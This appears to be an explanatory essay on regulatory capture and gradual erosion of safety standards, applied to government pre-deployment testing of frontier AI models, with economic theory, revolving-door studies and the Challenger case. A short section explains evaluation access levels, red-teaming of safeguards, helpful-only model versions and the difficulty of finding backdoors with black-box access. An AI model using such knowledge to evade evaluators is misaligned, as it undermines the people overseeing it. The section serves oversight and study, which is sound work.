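# Regulatory capture and the slow erosion of safety standards in government evaluation of AI models

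## What regulatory capture is and how governments test AI models

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, through its own efforts, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order under which developers of the most powerful AI models could give the US government access to a model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other partners. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June with a limit of 30 days. A change like that may be the result of capture or of something else.

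Three public bodies come up repeatedly in the argument. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. CAISI and UK AISI have no such law behind them.

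### The conditions for capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) gives the definition that later writers on AI have adapted. Under this definition, an industry has captured regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen while legislators write a law or while officials apply one. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to define the public interest in a way that others could show to be wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They also have to show that the industry sought this change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

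A rule that benefits the industry is not proof of capture, since it can suit firms by coincidence, by mistake, or because it serves both them and the public. Motive doesn't prove capture either, because nearly every regulated firm has one. Carpenter and Moss compare the hasty critic to an investigator who would convict a son of murder because the neighbours heard him quarrel with his father a few days earlier. Their best candidate for a proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former US agency that controlled entry into the airline business, but even there they find the proof of the airlines' intent and action incomplete. They accept that such a strict standard will miss some real capture, but they think it is far more common for people to see capture where there is none.

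*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a somewhat broader definition for AI. It requires an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers, without separately requiring intent. Both definitions depend on what the public interest is, and people disagree about that for AI. In 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but experts also mentioned innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, which can conflict with it. Carpenter, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, suggested inferring the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works tolerably well for an agency with a founding statute, but helps much less with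 a voluntary scheme under an executive order, because no legislature has voted on it.

The cut from 90 days to 30 is not enough to establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. They look for consistent or repeated movement in one direction, and this is a single change. A critic would also have to argue that the public needed the longer period.

Capture can be corrosive, weakening or removing rules on paper or in enforcement, or it can add rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think most of the alarm in recent decades has been about corrosive capture. Their plausible examples include two US banking agencies that ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not bind federally chartered lenders. In entry-barrier capture, established firms win requirements that they can afford but new or smaller rivals cannot. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*,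 fears this outcome for AI because he expects the largest technology companies to shape any law written specifically for their products. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about rules that are too weak or absent. A shorter review period would be corrosive capture, if it is capture at all.

Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the industry reduces the public benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the rules, or replacing both the rules and the agency. The distinction matters for AI testing because a critic can think a 30-day review is too short and still prefer it to no review.

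### Consultation, incapacity and political control

Officials who test AI models have to talk to the companies that build them. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) said it chose its first priorities after discussions with industry and academia. Wei and colleagues regard such participation as inevitable and often desirable, since companies have technical knowledge that officials lack. It becomes capture only if the result unjustly puts private interests ahead of public ones.

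A concession to industry can also be right on its merits. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) favour longer tests but acknowledge that developers may keep changing a model in the weeks before release. A long review can end up assessing a version that differs too much from the one the public gets. An official who shortened a review for that reason would be making a compromise, whether or not the companies had asked for it.

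Some agencies fail because they have too little money or too few staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026). An evaluator with so little money will miss things even if no company ever lobbies it. Calling the shortage capture would require evidence that the industry arranged it, but at least one large company, ChatGPT maker OpenAI, urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A shortage can still make information capture more likely, in which a regulator depends on the firms it regulates for the facts and expertise it needs to judge them.

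Finally, elected politicians may take control of an agency for their own reasons. In October 2026 CNA carried a report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through elected institutions is less likely to meet their definition of capture than a weakening that starts inside an agency, because voters have had a chance to approve it. But it would not be safe to assume the two are mutually exclusive.

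Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials closer to the president could mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. If companies had sought that result, it would be regulatory capture through political control. Other observers expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the product a company makes by adding a user interface, safety filters and other parts to the model. Evaluators care about the difference because a filter can hide what the underlying model can do. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release.

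The developer begins by giving the evaluator access, often through a connection to its own servers, so that the model itself never leaves the company. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths:

- With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on data of their choice.
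- White-box access opens the model's internal workings in full, for inspection and for alteration.

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Charnock and colleagues consider such access unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible questions.

Evaluators also need versions of the model with the safeguards removed. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, and separate filters block others, so a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for someone who got past these defences. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and can let evaluators switch off the filters. Evaluators test the safeguards separately, by trying to break them.

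In 2024, the AI Safety Institute listed four kinds of tests, which vary in cost and depth. Automated question sets test a model's abilities broadly but not deeply. On an early set of 101 microbiology questions, models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to draw out a model's harmful abilities. Uplift studies compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, the model gets tools and a long task to carry out with little supervision.

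Under the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with the tools they already have, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so the maximum in the US order is close to the EU minimum, which makes it harder to call 30 days plainly inadequate. But the order says "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer a week and still comply.

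After testing a model, the evaluator reports to the developer and may later publish its results. It may have little to compare those results with. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones, and Charnock and colleagues class this assurance as a minimal form of disclosure. The AI Safety Institute planned to publish only some of its results, leaving out commercial secrets and sensitive security information, and it kept its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Those reasons are sound, but the secrecy leaves outsiders with no easy way to check whether a test was demanding or whether somebody softened a finding.

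An evaluator without legal powers can find a dangerous capability, tell the developer in time to fix it, and warn ministers, but it cannot demand a model, insist on deeper access, order a repair or delay a release. The AI Safety Institute described itself as "not a regulator" and as a secondary check. It said it was not responsible for developers' release decisions, and it did not aim to certify any system as safe. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with that of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AI companies can limit the access of the independent firms that evaluate them, or do without them. A government evaluator that needs developers' consent to see their next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

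Strictly speaking, a body with no powers has no regulation for an industry to divert, but the industry can work to keep it powerless. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study counted an absence of regulation among the possible outcomes of capture.

### Where a concession can be made

A government that wants to test AI models must decide which models to cover, whether developers must submit them, how thorough the test will be in depth and length, and what consequences a finding will have. It can make concessions on each of these four decisions. The US order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, contains an example of all four.

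Whether a model is covered depends on a threshold. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute chose models partly by how much computation their training used. Under the US order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was not especially good at hacking could fall outside the category. Because the test is classified, the public would have trouble noticing if officials changed the threshold.

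Submission under the order is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, calls a voluntary framework a workable starting point. But under such a framework, the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to take part.

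The order does not require access to a version of the model without safeguards or to the model's internal workings. Its 30-day period ends when the model is released to "other trusted partners", which may happen before the public release.

The order sets no consequence for a bad finding. A developer could learn from the government that its model is dangerous and still release it on the planned date. A stricter rule might require a repair, a delay or a public explanation.

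These decisions affect one another. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information about a model is less valuable when the test is short, because evaluators have no time to use it, and that such information cannot replace deeper access when a flaw is visible only from inside the model. An official who gives up two weeks of testing in one negotiation and access to the version without safeguards in the next may weaken the evaluation more than either concession alone would suggest.

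## How scholars explained capture, and what the evidence on revolving doors shows

Scholars have tried since the 1950s to explain why officials give ground to the firms they oversee. Early theories were about how agencies age and how much political power industries have. Later writers paid more attention to what officials know and whom they meet. Economists have also measured how officials treat firms that might later employ them. Their results for US patent examiners seem at first to contradict those for securities lawyers.

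### Ageing agencies and the market for regulation

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. In a letter that Carpenter and Moss reprint, Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision of railroads, though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected it to lean further towards "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older.

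Olney's letter influenced the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described a life cycle of agencies. A scandal or crisis leads to a campaign for regulation, and the new agency starts out energetic. Then the public and the legislature turn to other matters. The agency still has to deal with the industry every day and has few other allies, so it starts to avoid conflict, and in old age it mostly protects the industry's existing arrangements. This can happen without bribery. But age alone cannot explain why some old agencies stay vigorous or some new ones are weak from the start.

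The University of Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) dropped the assumption that agencies begin by serving the public. He argued that industries acquire regulation, and that officials design and operate it mainly for the industry's benefit. In his account, industries demand regulation because the state can pay them subsidies, keep out their competitors or hold up their prices, and politicians supply it because they need votes and money. According to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous.

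Stigler also had to explain how small groups get their way in a democracy. The economist Mancur Olson had given much of the answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that people with a large individual stake organise more easily than people who each have a small one. Suppose a proposed rule would bring five firms $400 million each and cost 100 million people $30 each. The firms would gain $2 billion and the public would lose $3 billion, leaving the country $1 billion worse off. If a lobbying campaign for the rule costs $20 million, any one of the firms could pay for all of it and still gain $380 million.

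The public could match that campaign for 20 cents a head, but somebody would have to tell 100 million people about the rule and collect the money. Each person would do best to let the others pay, since a single contribution makes no difference to the outcome. If one person in a thousand gave the full $30, the opponents would raise only $3 million. The public's position is probably even worse with a safety rule, because each person loses a little protection against an accident that may never happen.

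Stigler's theory is less able to explain rules that were adopted despite industry opposition. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

The economist Sam Peltzman had already softened the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his version, a regulator wants as much political support as possible and can draw it from several groups at once. Suppose every $10 taken from each citizen and given to the firms gains a politician four percentage points at the next election. The first $10 also loses one point among annoyed voters, the second loses three and the third loses six, because people notice larger losses more. The politician will stop at $20, since the third $10 would lose two points on balance. The firms still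 gain at the public's expense, but by less than they wanted.

On Peltzman's theory, a halfway result doesn't prove that a regulator is independent, because a regulator who cared only about political support would often reach one too.

### An agency that can keep quiet

Stigler and Peltzman paid little attention to the difference between the politicians who write the rules and the officials who apply them. Dal Bó's review, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), begins with their approach, then turns to three-level models, in which officials have discretion because they know things the politicians don't. Laffont and Tirole developed an influential one of these models in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

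In a simple version of the model, Congress sets the prices a monopoly may charge without knowing the firm's costs. The firm knows them, and the agency sometimes finds them out. If the agency reports that costs are low, Congress cuts the prices, so the firm is willing to pay something for the agency's silence to keep its extra profit.

Congress can prevent this collusion by making honesty pay better. In simplified form, and in notation that is not Laffont and Tirole's own, it has to satisfy the condition

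R ≥ k × S

Here S is the firm's stake, the profit it would lose if the agency reported the truth, and k is the value officials get from each dollar the firm spends on winning them over. This value is usually well below 1 because bribery is illegal and the firm has to use indirect favours, such as a job some years later. R is the reward officials receive for reporting what they found.

Suppose a water company would lose $100 million if the agency revealed the company's true costs, and each dollar it spends on favours is worth 20 cents to officials. Its favours would be worth at most $20 million to them, so Congress would have to reward honest officials with at least that much. Governments rarely pay civil servants such sums, but Congress can reduce the company's stake or the value of its favours to officials. If Congress rewrites the price rules so that hiding the truth earns the company only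 $40 million, a reward of $8 million is enough. If it instead bans officials from joining the company for several years, and each dollar spent on favours is then worth only 5 cents to them, a reward of $5 million is enough even with $100 million at stake.

Laffont and Tirole conclude that the best response to the danger of capture is to reduce the stakes that interest groups have in regulation. To protect itself against a captured agency, a government will choose what economists call low-powered incentives, under which a firm keeps little of whatever it saves. The firm then gains less by hiding its costs, but it also gains less by cutting them. Pressure from consumers is also a danger in the model, because it may lead a firm with several products to charge the same price for all of them.

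Laffont and Tirole also disagree with Stigler that regulation simply goes to the group with the highest willingness to pay. They argue that a group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, which in their model means that Congress doesn't learn what the industry knows. One explanation is that an official can hide a real finding much more easily than invent a convincing false one, so an agency can easily help a firm that wants a finding kept quiet.

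An AI evaluator has the same kind of private knowledge when it finds a dangerous capability before release. But under the US order of June 2026, a bad finding has no set consequence, so a developer has little reason to pay for silence. The developer's stake is low, as Laffont and Tirole recommend, but only because the review has so little power. If a later law let the government delay a release, that stake could rise to months of sales, and the officials who run the tests would need better protection than they do now.

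### Capture without a bribe

In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a form of information capture in which interest groups can bury US agencies in complex material, because the agencies must consider every submission when they write a rule. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, pairs this with the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's observation that an agency acting in good faith may depend on firms for information and be unable to review it sceptically. In both cases, officials may sincerely believe they are following the evidence. An evaluator with one week to test an AI model could face either problem, since the developer decides most of what the evaluator sees.

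Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook through shared background, status and contact. He begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees that she said broke state law. During the litigation, the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this left Citibank subject only to the rules of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. In 2003 the same regulator proposed to override more state law and received over 2,700 comment letters. Excluding form letters, the vast majority opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the core of it.

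The regulator could defend its position on the Smiley case because one national standard might lower the cost of credit. Kwak concedes that reasonable people could disagree about much of the financial deregulation before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, but he wants to explain why officials so often sided with the banks. He proposes that regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle.

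Psychologists and economists have found effects of the first two kinds in experiments. Swiss army officer trainees, assigned to platoons at random, were more trusting of members of their own platoon. In another experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores but actually almost at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. None of the participants was regulating a bank, so the experiments show only that such influences exist. Kwak adds an anecdote from 2010, when a team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. When an executive mistook an employee of the institution's regulator for a member of the team, the man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

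Before 2010, no federal agency's main task was to protect bank customers, so few people became bank regulators to do that. Kwak contrasts them with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom probably applied because they wanted to protect the environment. That could help explain why writers often cite the EPA as an agency that industry has not captured, even though it was over 40 years old when Kwak wrote and should have been in decline according to Bernstein's theory.

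### Patent examiners and securities lawyers

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the firms it regulates, in either direction. It can bring an agency expertise that it could not otherwise afford. It can also spread an industry's outlook within the agency, as in Kwak's account, or tempt officials to please a future employer. But officials who want firms to hire them for their skill have a reason to be strict, because a tough record is evidence of competence.

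Few agencies keep records detailed enough to test these possibilities, but the US Patent and Trademark Office does. Its examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent and how broad the patent should be. Many leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors. In the working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann matched just over one million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

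Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The lower estimate, about 8.5 percentage points, adjusts for differences in how generous examiners are and how strong firms' applications are. The difference is substantial, since the patent office grants about 63% of all applications.

A sceptic might reply that examiners simply admire certain firms, approve their work for good reasons and later apply there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tried several ways of ruling this out:

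- They looked at firms that might have hired an examiner but did not. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer.
- They compared good and bad years for jobs. The advantage for future employers averaged 16 percentage points when private employers were hiring strongly and 7.4 points when they were not.
- They used the location of each examiner's old university, which helps predict where the examiner will want to work. Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near it, while those who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

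The patents also appear to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which is a common but rough sign of low quality. Examiners could not have produced these results by picking easy applications from favoured firms, because the office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical speciality. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that anybody struck a deal, and the data would look the same if examiners were merely avoiding annoying a possible employer.

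deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, reached a more reassuring result for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study about 31% had left for private law firms, 11% had gone elsewhere and 58% were still at the SEC. To judge how tough each lawyer had been, deHaan and colleagues looked at the damages collected, at whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and at whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

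SEC lawyers who later joined law firms won larger damages than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, but did not differ in how often their cases led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The result was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, and who should have been most tempted to go easy. They had been tougher on all three measures. Moving from the middle of the scale of specialisation in SEC defence to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

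Perhaps the best lawyers both win more and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues doubt that talent explains everything, because able lawyers who left for other kinds of firm were not as tough. They also found some signs of favouritism. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff. In a smaller sample, lawyers who came to the SEC from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than the rest.

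The difference in what the new employers gain helps reconcile the two studies. A law firm that files patents profits directly when an examiner approves an application. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who know how the SEC builds a case, and a prosecutor who has won large damages has demonstrated that knowledge. Clients may also be more willing to pay for a defender who had a reputation for severity as a prosecutor.

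Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues mostly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. In the second comparison, a lawyer who was strict in general but mild towards one future employer could still have raised the averages for those who left. The patent data contain a similar pattern. Patents granted by examiners who later left received about 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues, and the drop in quality appeared only for firms that hired these examiners or might have done so.

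Leniency is also easier to conceal in some decisions than in others. Supervisors at the patent office mostly approve junior examiners' work with little scrutiny, whereas civil cases brought by the SEC are public, and weak handling could embarrass the lawyer. An SEC lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour would do better to argue against bringing charges, but the SEC does not release data on people it investigated and never charged. deHaan and colleagues tried to get around this gap by studying cases with heavy media coverage, where lawyers would have less freedom to drop charges, and found no sign of leniency there. This result is helpful, but it is only indirect evidence about the cases that were dropped. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, makes a related objection in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, arguing that quantitative studies may miss subtle effects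 of the revolving door.

Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier work on bank examiners tended not to find capture. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that judgements of the revolving door can differ between agencies.

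Government AI evaluators have something in common with both groups. The company whose model they are testing may also be a possible employer, as with the patent firms, and much of the work is confidential. But AI companies also hire people to find flaws in their models, so an evaluator can impress them by finding serious ones. Nobody can repeat either study on AI evaluators, because governments test too few models and publish too few of the results. The patent evidence suggests that the risk is greatest when one person has wide discretion, little supervision and a particular employer in mind.

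Studies of people who pass through the revolving door also leave out those who never do. A writer in ProMarket found that none of the SEC's upper and middle enforcement managers in January 2020 had worked for lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. None of the enforcement lawyers identified as working there in 2015 left for traditional work of that kind either. The writer suggests that cultural capture may explain this, in which case the SEC's outlook could favour the defence even if no individual lawyer gave a firm special treatment.

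Neither study settles whether governments should restrict such moves. Despite their findings, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a compulsory gap between jobs could discourage talented people from working for the patent office. deHaan and colleagues expect that a ban would force the SEC to pay more or accept weaker applicants.

### Inferring capture from results

Critics of capture theory object that its users often infer capture from outcomes they dislike. Stigler encouraged this when he wrote, in a later note that Carpenter and Moss quote, that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. The economist Roger Noll saw a risk of tautology, because every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, usually along with an organisation that represents them.

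Carpenter and Moss give an example from workplace safety. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the US limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but a rule can also survive because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing American law, or public support. Olney's letter is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it records only what one railroad lawyer expected the commission to do. Carpenter and Moss point out that it does not show what the commission did.

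They also think that loose claims of capture have done practical harm, because critics tend to go straight from alleging capture to demanding deregulation. In the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older and more extreme diagnoses. As a remedy, they propose the standard of proof described earlier.

Few claims of capture meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent study comes closer than most because it measures favourable treatment and rules out several innocent explanations. But Tabakovic and Wollmann count as capture any special treatment that results from an official's wish to be hired, whether or not the firm did anything to bring it about. Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that the law firms had sought leniency. By their standard, widespread leniency that examiners showed entirely on their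 own initiative would be a serious problem but not capture.

Cultural capture is even harder to prove, because an official who has absorbed an industry's outlook will have respectable reasons for every decision. Kwak, in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), says the hard part of his work was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. He accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to show that it determined a policy, but he thinks governments should still guard against it, because rules that deal only with bribery leave an industry free to use every other kind of influence. His argument is a good reason to vary whom an agency hires and whom its staff hear from.

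## How small exceptions become the accepted standard

Oversight can weaken without anyone trying to weaken it. An official with a deadline grants an exception for a sensible reason, nothing goes wrong, and the next official treats that exception as the normal standard. After enough exceptions, the standard in use may be one that nobody would have approved at the start.

Standards can erode in this gradual way without an industry intending the change and bringing it about, so the erosion is not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But firms can speed it up by asking for one small exception at a time, which usually meets less resistance than asking officials to scrap a rule. When both capture and gradual erosion may have occurred, as in the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

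The best-known study of how safety standards erode is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan argued that the cause was a mistake years in the making rather than misconduct. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a repeated departure from a standard as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

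### From burnt seals to a safety margin

The shuttle's two booster rockets consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither organisation had expected any hot gas to touch the rings.

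A 1977 pressure test showed that the joints opened slightly under load, when they should have tightened. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the movement would cause significant problems, and NASA kept the design.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into one of the rings. Nobody mentioned it at the readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not give it a tracking number, although other anomalies got one. A year later Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had built up in the rocket. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived that requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

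The burns became an accepted risk after the tenth flight, in February 1984, which damaged two more rings. Thiokol calculated that a burn could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held the pressure, which left a margin of about 5%. Marshall concluded in its problem log that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". Engineers had been asking why the rings burned, but from then on a launch depended on whether the rings might burn too deeply.

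Meanwhile, NASA had raised the air pressure that technicians used to check the assembled joints for leaks. The air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later shot through the holes onto the rings. The share of flights with damage in the rocket nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase and to 88% after the second. Thiokol and NASA knew the leak check could cause burns, but they kept it because it showed whether the rings could seal.

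In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Soot got past the first ring in two joints between segments, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely, yet called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". By the time Thiokol's 18-page analysis reached NASA headquarters, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that left out temperature.

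Then a nozzle ring from a flight in April 1985 turned out to have burned 0.171 inches deep, nearly twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed, and only the backup ring had held, though it was damaged too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally blocks flights until engineers resolve or explain the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

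When the commission later asked Mulloy how wide his safety margin had been, he compared the deepest burn in a joint between segments, 0.053 inches in 1981, with a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing, which gave him a factor of about two and a half. He was using a burn that the designers had never expected as part of his proof that the joint was safe.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the risk had been one in 25 per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 38% of the time, so nobody could tell from this reassuring record whether the shuttle was safe or very dangerous.

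### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers, and the company held a telephone conference with NASA that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

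The Presidential Commission took testimony from most of those present. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, recalled that somebody asked him to quantify his concern and he could not. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation. Boisjoly could not remember any engineer speaking in favour of launching.

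Lund told the commission that the burden of proof had switched that evening. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its rocket was ready, but this time it was trying to prove that the rocket would fail and could not do so with certainty.

The participants also compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that heat had affected the seals between segments on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F at launch.

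Challenger is a poor example of regulatory capture. The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the contractor, asked for a stricter temperature limit, and NASA officials resisted. The earlier years are less clear, since NASA accepted Thiokol's design over the objections of engineers at its own Marshall center. But both NASA and Thiokol were under schedule and cost pressure.

### Following the rules into danger

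Vaughan began her research looking for misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, she recalled choosing three of the most controversial rule violations in the commission's report for close study (Vaughan, 2004). She found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them. A waiver, for example, looked like a breach to outsiders, but the managers saw it as the correct procedure.

Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why engineers came to discount the warnings. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Record cold in Florida is a plausible example. Eventually, damage was so frequent that engineers took it as a sign the rocket was working as predicted.

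Two features of NASA made this worse. Its managers had to meet a schedule to secure annual funding from Congress, so they would stop flights for an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for a long study of an ambiguous one. Senior officials and safety staff also depended on the project engineers for information, a condition Vaughan calls structural secrecy. NASA's internal safety organisation could not run its own tests.

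Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the seal problem, but the commission found that headquarters officials had not heard about the launch constraint or Thiokol's worries about cold. Both accounts can be true if officials knew that the rings burned but not how seriously some engineers took it.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003) found that foam might have come off on every mission, and described NASA's response as another case of the normalization of deviance. This is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's idea than it seems, because she largely wrote that chapter herself, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*.

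### Pressure towards a boundary nobody can see

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a more general explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if its work crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers favour the cheaper ones and staff favour the easier ones, so the work tends to move away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

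The financial and workload limits are easy to notice, because accounts show losses and tired people complain. The safety limit is harder to see, especially in a system with several layers of protection, because if one layer fails, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How far one department can safely relax its standards therefore depends on how far the others have relaxed theirs, which it may not know.

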